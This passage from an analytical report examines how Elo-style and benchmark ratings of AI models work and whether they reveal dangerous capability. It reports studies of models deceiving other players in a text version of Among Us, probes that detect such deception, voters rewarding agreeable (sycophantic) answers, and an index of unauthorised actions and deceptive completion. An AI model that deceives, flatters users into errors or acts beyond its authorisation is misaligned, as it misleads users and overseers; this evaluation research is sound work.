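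How many points this adds depends on the number of votes. With 1,000 evenly split votes per version, the standard error is about 11 points, so publishing the best of 27 versions adds about 22 points. With 10,000 votes per version, doing so adds about 7. That is still close to the top model's lead on Arena on 22 October 2026, when Gemini 4 Argon was 8.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and each had just over 10,000 votes.

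The same calculation gives 14 points for the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. LMArena put the effect at about 11 points and said it would disappear as new votes arrived. New votes correct it, but slowly if the old ones still count. A model that was 12 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 3 points too high after another 9,000.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures were inconsistent. They gave about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differed, and the arithmetic supports this. For the best of ten to gain 100 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. That is far more than sampling error produces, so most of the gain would come from real differences in the versions'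 ability to win votes.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The difference is well within the range of chance, as LMArena pointed out, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097. Chance would produce a gap that large between equal models only about 3% of the time, so the versions probably differed in their appeal to voters.

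### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, shortly after testing its 27 private models. It announced an Arena score of 1,417 for the Maverick version, enough for second place, but that score belonged to an experimental chat version, not the model people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable version, which scored about 140 points less and ranked 32nd.

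Luck cannot explain a difference of 140 points. Even with only 1,000 votes per version, choosing the best of 27 equal versions would add only about 22 points. Voters preferred the experimental version's way of answering, and a 140-point gap predicts that they would choose it over the downloadable version 69% of the time. The high score was probably accurate for the experimental version, but it was a mistake to treat it as a score for the model that Meta released.

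Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025 it began marking scores as preliminary for models that had been tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes came in. In its April 2026 policy, Arena promises a public list of retired models. Companies that release a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release publicly, and Arena removes the score if the two differ.

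Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to limit the number of private versions and publish every score. Arena adopted neither proposal. Companies may still test multiple versions, and Arena shares the results of unreleased ones only with the company, so readers cannot tell whether a new score comes from the only version tested or the best of 27.

Arena says that its reweighting of votes keeps the scores unbiased regardless of how often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for pairs that met too often or too rarely, but it cannot supply results for pairs that never met. If C arrives after A has been retired, no weighting of the votes will show that A would have beaten C.

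### Fifty years of chess ratings

Chess federations have long dealt with changing pools. Under Elo's update, when two players have the same K-factor, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the total number of points changes mainly when people join or leave. Suppose nine equally strong players are rated 1800 and a child joins at 1200. If the ten play only each other and the child improves until all are equally good, their ratings settle around 1740. The original nine each lose about 60 points without playing any worse, which is called deflation. The opposite, inflation, happens when beginners join at too high a rating, lose points and quit, leaving those points with the other players.

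FIDE's ratings for weaker players became seriously deflated. FIDE had lowered its minimum rating in steps, to 1000 by 2012, which brought in many beginners and children who improved faster than their ratings. Low-rated players began to score better against higher-rated ones than the tables predicted. On 1 March 2024, FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, and raised the minimum to 1400.

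For Anna, Ben and Carla, the players rated 1800, 1600 and 1400 in the earlier example, the new ratings would have been 1880, 1760 and 1640. Ben would have gained 160 points without playing a game. The gap between Anna and Ben would have shrunk from 200 points to 120, and Anna's expected score against Ben would have fallen from 76% to 67%. No choice of anchor could have changed the gaps in this way, because an anchor shifts every rating by the same amount.

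People suspected that top chess ratings had inflated. In 1979 Anatoly Karpov was the only active player rated above 2700, and by 2012 there were more than 40. Either top players had become stronger or 2700 had become easier to reach. Game results alone cannot show which, because the players of 1979 never played those of 2012 when both were in their prime.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, measured skill by the quality of players' moves instead. They used a chess program much stronger than any human to evaluate the available moves in each position, then fitted a model of how likely a player was to choose each move, given how much worse it was than the best one. The model describes a player with two numbers: sensitivity, the ability to notice small differences between moves, and consistency, the ability to avoid large mistakes. They fitted these numbers to games between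 players with known ratings and compared games from the late 1970s, early 1990s and late 2000s.

Players with the same rating made moves of about the same quality in each period. Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been little or no inflation, so the growing number of players above 2700 reflected better chess. The comparison is imperfect because later players had trained with computers and may have learned to choose moves that computers favour. But unlike the ratings, it relies on a standard outside the pool.

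A comparable check for AI models needs a reliable judge that does not change. A program can check in the same way every year whether code runs or a proof is valid. Nobody has a similar judge for the open-ended questions that make up much of Arena's traffic, and people's idea of a good answer may change as models improve.

### Linking two scales

Exam boards face the same problem every year. They need new questions because the old ones become known, but a score should represent the same ability as before. Their solution, test equating, requires the old and new tests to have something in common, usually a set of questions. Boards can instead give both tests to the same people, or to groups chosen at random from one population, so that any difference in scores comes from the tests.

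Suppose last year's exam and this year's share some questions, and students averaged 60% on each exam. If last year's students got 60% of the shared questions right and this year's got 70%, this year's students are better and their exam was harder. Without the shared questions, the equal averages would make it look as if nothing had changed.

The shared questions have to remain equally difficult, which is hard to ensure. In 1986 the US National Assessment of Educational Progress found an implausibly large fall in reading scores among 9- and 17-year-olds since 1984. Beaton and Zwick (1990) traced much of it to changes in the test booklets, including the order of unchanged questions and the material around them. They advised keeping the test the same when measuring change. Arena's new website design had a similar effect on Gemini.

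Old models can link two sets of AI ratings in the way that shared questions link two versions of a test. Suppose five saved models are in both last year's pool and this year's, and each is rated about 50 points lower in the new calculation. Adding 50 points to every new rating puts the two years on one scale. If four of the five fell by 50 points and the other by 120, something about that model or its testing has probably changed, and evaluators can leave it out. If the strongest of the five fell by 20 and the weakest by 80, the gaps between ratings have widened, and evaluators must rescale the new ratings as well as shift them. Evaluators could not detect either problem with only one shared model.

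AI evaluators have an advantage over chess federations and exam boards because a saved model does not change. They could keep a range of saved models, from weak to strong, and regularly have voters compare them with new models on both a fixed sample of prompts and current prompts. They would need to add stronger models to the range as AI improved, because when a saved model loses 99% of its matches, the results give little information about how far behind it is. Companies would also have to keep old models running or let evaluators run them, but many companies withdraw models within a few years.

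## Whether winning comparisons shows dangerous capability

Even if Arena solved every problem with its changing pool of models, so that a score of 1500 meant the same thing each year, the score would still measure only how often voters prefer a model's answers to those of other models. To learn anything about danger from it, we need to know who votes, what they ask, and why they choose one answer over another.

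### Who votes on Arena

A user of Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and may then vote, after which the site reveals the models' names. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the results reflect who chooses to use the site and who chooses to vote. The judge is normally the person who wrote the prompt, not an examiner with an answer key.

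LMArena sorted the prompts it received in mid-2025 into overlapping categories. About 26% involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. The site labelled 37% as hard, but only 5.5% qualified for the stricter expert-level category it introduced that November. Few of these prompts are likely to resemble the work of making a weapon or breaking into a company's network.

Arena also has a ranking for prompts in the life and physical sciences, which is more relevant to biological risk than the overall one. But its voters still judge mostly by reading, and hardly anyone will try a laboratory procedure before voting on it. If two models explain how to grow cells and the better-written explanation gives the wrong temperature, an experienced biologist may notice the error, but other voters will probably prefer that explanation.

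### What the votes reward

Longer answers tend to win. *RSI Arena* (2026) used human votes to rate ten models, and the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. This could be because longer answers are more complete or because they look more thorough.

Style control is LMSYS's adjustment for length and formatting. With one feature of style, the equation is:

log-odds that A's answer wins = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + *c* × *d*

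Here *s* is the logarithm of each model's strength, *d* is the difference in style between the two answers, and *c* is how strongly votes are associated with that difference. To calculate *d* for length, LMSYS first divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by the sum of those lengths. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled *d* so that one unit is one standard deviation, and did the same for the numbers of list items, headings and bold phrases.

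The calculation can separate *c* from the models' strengths because answer lengths vary from prompt to prompt. If A does better against B on the prompts where A's answer is longer, *c* is positive.

| Style feature | Coefficient *c* | Elo points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 |
| List items | 0.031 | 5 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 3 |

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length. That leaves a lead of 27 points, so A would be expected to win only 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

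In LMSYS's ranking, controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These changes do not prove that voters had been fooled, because a model that explains its reasoning step by step writes more and may also be right more often. Adjusting for length would then remove some real quality along with the padding. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials.

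Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied a broader version of the method, which also adjusted for readability, sentence structure and vocabulary, to votes on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 18 Elo points, and one with more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds, equivalent to about 27. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, including gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48. But comparisons with outside benchmarks did not indicate that the adjusted ranking measured capability better, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

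Style control can also change the size of the gaps between models. In *RSI Arena*, it narrowed the spread of the ten models from 365 points to 208. If the spread is the distance between the best and worst models, the best model's odds of beating the worst fell from about 8 to 1 to about 3 to 1, based on the same votes. A safety threshold set in points would need to specify which scale it used, and there is no more reason to treat one as a measure of danger than the other.

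Voters seem to like an enthusiastic tone, though it matters less than length. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) used a language model to classify the tone of each answer and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Much of that advantage probably came from other features of the answers, because tone had only a small effect after controlling for length, formatting and the models' strengths. Adjusting for tone and emoji as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 and raised that of Claude 3.7.

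Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that the version Meta released ranked lower because it had "no tuning for that at all". The 140-point gap between the two versions suggests that training a model to please voters can raise its rating by that much. Nobody has shown that this training made the model better at the tasks that worry safety researchers.

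Voters might also reward a model for agreeing with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,759 Arena votes on conversations in which the user had made a claim. An AI grader judged how far each answer endorsed the claim. The two answers endorsed it equally in 52% of cases. In the rest, 59% of votes went to the answer that endorsed it more.

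Agreement is often the right response, and voters favoured it for true factual claims too. But the preference was stronger when users made mistaken claims about morality or their dealings with other people. In those cases, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, compared with 9 points overall. In the same test on a dataset designed to capture diverse values, annotators from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues judged the general effect weak, which seems fair. Still, a model that corrects its users' moral errors may get a lower Arena rating as a result.

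### Refusals and safety training

Safety training can lower a model's rating without making it less capable. There is little direct evidence on refusals, but in the tone data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to prompts such as "roast me", where voters favor models that play along over models that deflect. Users who ask for something dangerous are similarly likely to vote against models that refuse.

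Suppose two models are equally capable, but one refuses 5% of prompts and loses the vote each time. It wins half of the remaining votes, or 47.5% overall, and ends up 17 points behind because of a safeguard rather than a difference in capability.

Arena now publishes some scores that do not depend on votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on signals from real sessions where they carry out tasks for users. One signal, steerability, originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score. In September, Arena changed the formula to also count getting things right the first time.

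In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and "deceptive completion". The index is more relevant to safety than votes on which poem is better, but it measures how models behave on users' ordinary work, not what they could do for someone with bad intentions. A model that could break into a network on request, but never does so unasked, should score well.

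### Rating deception in a game

Other contests test abilities closer to those named in safety policies. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) rated AI models on deception by having them play a text version of the video game of that name. Each game puts five crewmates and two impostors on a spaceship. The crewmates have tasks to complete, and the impostors pretend to do tasks while killing the crewmates.

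When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or eject both impostors. The impostors win if they outnumber the crewmates or the game reaches 50 steps. The researchers gave the models the rules but no advice on how to deceive, and the models came up with their own tactics, such as casting suspicion on players who had merely walked away.

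Each model gets a deception Elo rating from its games as an impostor and a detection Elo rating from its games as a crewmate. Both ratings start at 1500, with a K-factor of 32. An impostor's expected score depends on the gap between its rating and the crewmates' average rating.

After 2,054 games among 18 models, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 had much higher deception ratings than the others. Small models and models not trained for reasoning were comparable to the leading models at detecting deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that frontier models were improving more at deceiving than at detecting deception.

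Detection ratings covered a narrower range than deception ratings, and team size may explain part of the difference. An impostor is one of two players on its team, while a crewmate is one of five, so a strong model has more influence on the result as an impostor. Detection ratings would therefore be closer together even if models differed as much in their ability to spot a liar as in their ability to deceive.

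A high deception rating shows that a model's team often wins as impostors against other AI models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso point out that the rating reflects capability, not willingness to deceive when the rules do not call for it, and that deception may work differently outside the game. They had not yet tested the models against people.

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, examined whether impostors win by deceiving. In more than 8,700 games with 21 models, he asked the players before and after each meeting how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. A successful liar should leave the crewmates less suspicious. But when every player in a game was a copy of the same model, the crewmates were on average more suspicious of the impostors after the meeting, and this was true for all 21 models. The impostors that won did so by killing crewmates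 and staying alive.

Mirakhor then matched different models against each other and compared their ratings with their measured skills.

| Rating method | Crewmate rating and detection | Impostor rating and deception | Impostor rating and survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| From win rates alone | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill, a rating system made for online games | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

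The figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. "Survival" combines staying alive with killing crewmates. With only 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. Changing the rating method did not help, because all three methods use only wins and losses, so they count a win by lying the same as a win by hiding.

Mirakhor's measure of deception covers only the effect of meetings. Killing someone where nobody can see is also concealment, so an impostor's rating may reflect a kind of stealth that matters for safety. Still, the results undermine the idea that a high rating shows skill at persuading others of false beliefs.

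The rules of the game also had a large effect. With four crewmates and one impostor, the impostor won 6.5% of games. Adding a second impostor raised the impostors' win rate to 54.4%, although the crewmates' accuracy in spotting impostors fell only from 0.87 to 0.75. That change in win rate equals about 490 Elo points, even though the models stayed the same.

### Rating persuasion by win rate

Evaluators can test persuasion with a similar contest. They choose a position, collect a human-written argument for it, have a model write another, and ask readers which is more persuasive. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins.

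A win rate of 50% shows that the model's arguments seem as persuasive as the human ones in the sample, so the result depends on who wrote the human arguments. A model that wins 80% of comparisons with comments from an internet forum might win only 30% against professional campaigners. Evaluators can instead compare the model's text with an older model's. A win rate above 50% then shows that the new model has improved on the older one, but not whether either can match a person.

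A model can win most comparisons but persuade few additional readers. Suppose the human argument changes the minds of 4 readers in 100 and the model's argument changes 5. If the model's version is always slightly clearer, readers might prefer it 90% of the time, a lead of 382 Elo points, although it convinces only one more reader in 100. Evaluators could measure the effect directly by recording people's opinions before and after reading, as Mirakhor did with the crewmates' suspicions.

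A model may be dangerous even if it wins only 50% of its comparisons. Someone running a disinformation campaign may not need arguments better than a person could write if the model can cheaply produce a million of them and tailor each to its reader.

Arena voters often cannot check which answer is correct, so the ratings partly measure persuasiveness. If ratings rise because models have become better at making wrong answers sound right, that would itself be a dangerous capability. But it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether ratings rose for that reason or because the answers improved.

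### Opponents and fixed obstacles

In Mirakhor's games between copies of the same model, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, won 60% of the time as the impostors, while the far stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 13%. This doesn't show that the small model is the more dangerous liar, because its opponents were copies of itself, which were worse at identifying impostors than any other crewmates in the test.

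Playing different models against each other reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If each new generation of models improved equally at deceiving and at detecting deception, impostors would keep winning the same share of games played within a generation. But the models would be getting better at lying to people, whose ability to spot lies would stay about the same.

Gregory Lewis points out that in games, winning is nearly the same as being good, but "the world, by and large, is PvE" (player versus environment, a gaming term for playing against challenges set by the game rather than against other players). A model that beats another in a coding contest 99.9% of the time has odds of winning of about 1,000 to 1, but it is not necessarily 1,000 times better at coding.

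Lewis thinks the link between ability and winning is imperfect even in chess. The best programs never lose to people, mostly because they do not make clear mistakes and partly because they find better moves. When they play each other from the normal starting position, they almost always draw, so tournament organisers have them start from positions that favour one side. The organisers could make the gap in ability between the same programs look larger or smaller by choosing different positions.

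Many tasks that matter for safety involve a fixed obstacle. A laboratory procedure either works or fails, and it gets no easier when a model beats last year's model. This matters especially when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, each as hard as beating an opponent rated 1500, and failing any step ends the attack. Suppose also that a company releases six models, each rated 200 points higher than the one before.

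| Rating | Wins against previous model | Completes one step | Completes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | – | 24% | less than 0.0001% |
| 1500 | 76% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1700 | 76% | 76% | 6% |
| 1900 | 76% | 91% | 39% |
| 2100 | 76% | 97% | 73% |
| 2300 | 76% | 99% | 91% |

The rating rises steadily, with each model beating its predecessor equally often. The chance of completing the attack is close to zero for the first two models, 6% for the third, and 73% for the fifth. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have no reason to expect that jump.

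The example assumes that the steps are equally hard, that success on one does not affect the next, and that the attacker gets a single attempt. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 9% at a rating of 1500 and 99.9% at 1700, so the jump would come earlier and be sharper. To predict when the jump will come, evaluators need to know how hard the steps are, which they cannot learn from comparisons between models. They could learn this by testing models on the steps, treating each step as an opponent.

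### Where relative strength matters

A supporter of Elo-style ratings can reply that some harms do depend on relative strength. As attackers improve, companies also use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks, so the danger depends on how much better the attackers' models are than the companies'. If an attacker and a defender are both rated 1600 and each gains 200 points, the attacker still succeeds half the time. A test against last year's defences would wrongly show a large increase in danger.

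This is a strong argument for rating attackers and defenders against each other, though it doesn't support ratings based on votes. It also depends on defenders using the better models. Suppose a hospital cannot replace its old software and stays at 1600 while attackers improve from 1600 to 1800 and then 2000. The attackers' success rate against it rises from 50% to 76% and then 91%, even if the leading technology companies have kept pace. A single rating for defence would hide the hospital's growing vulnerability, which matters because attackers can choose their targets.

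Relative strength also matters when a developer uses one model to catch deception by another, so a game such as Among Us seems to measure something relevant. But a developer may be able to inspect a model's internal activity, which a crewmate cannot do. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of the model Phi-4. The probes separated deceptive statements in the game from honest ones with a score above 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A model that often fools other players might therefore fail to fool a developer who uses probes, at least if probes work as well on stronger models.

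The reply is weakest for biological weapons. Vaccines and controls on the sale of DNA can improve, but many of the obstacles to making a weapon are practical problems, such as keeping a culture alive, that nobody is working to make harder. Once a model can guide a novice past them, its rank against other models makes no difference to the danger.

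## Rating models against tasks instead of each other

A task can serve as an opponent even though it never improves. Evaluators count a pass as a win for the model and a failure as a win for the task, then fit a rating for each.

Ratings against tasks rise when all models improve together, but ratings from contests between models do not. An answer key or a program usually determines whether a model passes a task, so a pleasant tone or a longer answer does not raise its rating.

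### How Epoch AI joins benchmarks

The ECI treats each benchmark as one opponent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, scores rise quickly once models reach that level, but if they range from easy to very hard, scores rise slowly.

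Few models have scores on every benchmark, so the method relies on models with scores on several. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. A middling model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. A new model has a score only on the hard benchmark, 73%, so its capability is 4. The old and new models have no benchmark in common, but their capabilities can be compared because the middling model has scores on both benchmarks.

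Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the 1,324 actual scores. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and leaves out Elo-style ratings, such as those from WebDev Arena, because the equation only works with scores between 0 and 1.

As with Elo ratings, the fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

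Because Epoch fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the gap between them would stay at 20 points even if new data showed that GPT-5 was 10% further ahead than Epoch had thought. Every other gap would shrink by about 9% instead. Epoch says it may revisit the two fixed points as models and benchmarks change.

To convert two models' scores on a benchmark into a capability gap, we divide the difference between their log-odds by the benchmark's slope. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 nano scores 8% and GPT-5 mini scores 19% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Their log-odds are −2.44 and −1.45, a difference of 0.99. If FrontierMath's slope were 0.3 per ECI point, the gap would be 3.3 points. The models' published ECI scores, which also reflect their results on other benchmarks, are 138.81 and 141.96. These differ by 3.15 points, so a slope of about 0.3 fits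 this pair.

Unlike an Elo point, an ECI point doesn't change the odds by a fixed factor, because slopes differ between benchmarks. Epoch calls the ECI scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But as Gregory Lewis argued, that depends on the assumed curve.

Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting the scores by comparing them with those of familiar models. By their estimates, o1-mini was about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also compared the scores with time horizons, which measure the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. The capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This is reassuring because the two measures use different data. However, any two quantities that rose steadily over the same years would also be strongly correlated.

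### DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) publishes ratings that look like chess ratings. In May it reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It based the ratings on results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

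CAISI treats each task as a separate opponent and fits the Rasch model, which it chose because the model is simple and predicts well. Every task has the same slope, so a 200-point rise roughly triples the odds of solving any task. This matches the Elo scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. The fit weights domains equally, and benchmarks equally within each domain.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
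|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
| Average of three mathematics tests | 98% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
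| Rating | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek means its odds of solving any given task should be 14 times as high. The benchmark scores seem to imply a much smaller gap. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek scored 32%, which is a fivefold difference in odds, or about 290 points. The gap is even smaller on most of the other benchmarks.

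Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are rated 600 and the other half 1460. GPT-5.5 should solve 98% of the first group and 24% of the second, for an average of 61%. DeepSeek should solve 76% and 2%, for an average of 39%. These averages imply a gap of only 154 points, although the gap is 460 on every task. Readers therefore can't convert a benchmark average directly into points on CAISI's scale. The ECI accounts for this by giving a benchmark of mixed difficulty a gentler slope.

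CAISI's main conclusion was that DeepSeek trailed the frontier by about eight months, because it performed much like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. This conclusion depends less on the rating scale than the 460-point gap does, because the ratings are used only to match DeepSeek to the right American model, and the lag is then calculated from that model's release date. Doubts about whether the scale has equal intervals therefore hardly affect the conclusion, but the choice of benchmarks still matters.

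### Which tests count, and for how much

When two models attempt the same tasks, the Rasch model gives the higher rating to the one with the larger weighted total of passes, whichever tasks it passed. DeepSeek did better than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, but its rating was 199 points lower because it was far behind in cyber, abstract reasoning and PortBench. Other weights could change the order, as simple averages of CAISI's scores illustrate.

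| Domains, weighted equally | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 83% | 71% | 63% |
| All except abstract reasoning | 84% | 73% | 67% |
| Science and mathematics | 93% | 88% | 89% |
| Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% |

The averages cover only the nine benchmarks for which CAISI published scores, so they can't reproduce its ratings. But someone who cared only about science and mathematics would put DeepSeek slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, while someone worried about cyberattacks would put it far behind. Equal weights are a reasonable default for a general index, but they aren't based on any theory of which abilities matter, let alone which are dangerous.

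DeepSeek chose different benchmarks for its own technical report, and on those its model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI says it committed to its test suite in advance, without regard to the results, which is a good defence against the charge that it picked tests that made DeepSeek look bad.

Another objection is that outsiders can't check whether a private test's tasks are faulty, or whether its software suits some models better than others. They have to trust the evaluator, in this case CAISI, a US agency comparing American models with Chinese ones. CAISI counted two of its benchmarks as held out: PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which only a few outside parties may have seen. Keeping tasks secret does stop developers from training on them. Epoch AI cites some evidence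 that makers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, so public tests may overstate those models' abilities.

The scores on the two software benchmarks are not enough to tell whether the secrecy was justified. DeepSeek was only 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 34 points behind on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, had almost the same pair of scores as DeepSeek. Both companies may have tuned their models to the public test, or PortBench may simply separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply.

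CAISI's later reports make the objection less pressing. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, describes CTF-Archive as public and names only PortBench as non-public among the nine current benchmarks of capability. The suite had also changed, with 15 benchmarks and none for abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had done poorly. Ratings from May and July therefore measure slightly different mixtures of abilities, even though a rating point represents the same change in odds in both.

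The estimated lag of Chinese models also varies with the tests. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, on CAISI's overall scale, and to Opus 4.6, four months older, on a separate cyber scale. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also found it level with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only with Opus 4.5, seven months older, on another set of cyber tests. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, leads the open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index, and Barry estimates their lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

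Another weakness of the ECI is that it treats each benchmark as a single unit. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any new information. A subject with many small benchmarks can therefore count for more than a subject with one large one.

### What evaluators can rerun

Fixed tasks solve much of the problem of a changing pool. An evaluator can give a new model the same tasks that an older model took, and another evaluator can repeat the test. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly. Evaluators cannot repeat a vote on Arena in this way because the original voter is no longer available.

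Once evaluators know how hard the tasks are, they could also freeze those difficulties and rate each new model without changing the older models' ratings. Epoch freezes them when it calculates scores for a single subject. For the general index, it refits everything together, so a model's score may shift slightly when other models' results are added. Those shifts would be small if the tasks' difficulties were well established.

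Even when the tasks are fixed, a model's rating depends on the budget and tools it is given. CAISI gave models a budget of text, measured in tokens, and the same basic software for working through each task. With a larger budget, a model might solve more tasks and get a higher rating, even though neither the model nor the tasks had changed. An attacker may have a larger budget and more tools than CAISI allowed.

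Small details of a test's setup can change a model's rating substantially when its score is near the top of a benchmark. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt supplied by the developer, which consisted of a few lines about how to lay out an answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. The model scored 98.6% on one of these tests. A fall of five percentage points from there would cut its odds of answering correctly almost fivefold, equivalent to about 270 Elo points on that benchmark.

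### Thin links and missing hard tasks

Joining benchmarks works only if enough models have been tested on more than one. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 of a possible 6,802 scores, so more than four fifths of their table was empty, even after excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that smaller models have less complete coverage because Epoch prefers to test frontier models.

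In the earlier example, a single model linked the easy benchmark to the hard one. Suppose its developer had trained it on questions like those in the easy benchmark, and it scored 95% there instead of 88%. Its estimated capability would rise from 2 to 2.9. Because it would still score 27% on the hard benchmark, the fit would raise that benchmark's estimated difficulty to 3.9. That would raise the new model's estimated capability to 4.9, a gain of almost a whole unit from another model's inflated score on a test the new model never took. In real data, many models link each pair of benchmarks, which reduces the effect of such an error. But if most developers had tuned their models to the same old tests, the errors would all be in the same direction.

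Hard benchmarks are also difficult to place on the scale because models far below their difficulty score close to zero. A model with a capability of 3 should score 1.8% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 7 and 0.7% on one with a difficulty of 8. With 100 questions, that is the difference between about two correct answers and one. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well. Using such a benchmark to estimate how far today's models are from a dangerous skill may therefore make them seem further away than they are.

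At the other end, benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models. In CAISI's July results, five leading models scored at least 95% on all three mathematics tests. On one of them, which has 58 problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in that comparison, scored 95%, a difference of about two answers. Mythos Preview was far ahead in software and cyber, however.

*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in test design. If the questions are all of similar difficulty, the test measures models precisely at that level and barely at all elsewhere. Varying the difficulty widely covers a larger range, but leaves so few questions at each level that the results are noisy. The first design looks better for a safety threshold, provided the evaluators know roughly where the threshold is.

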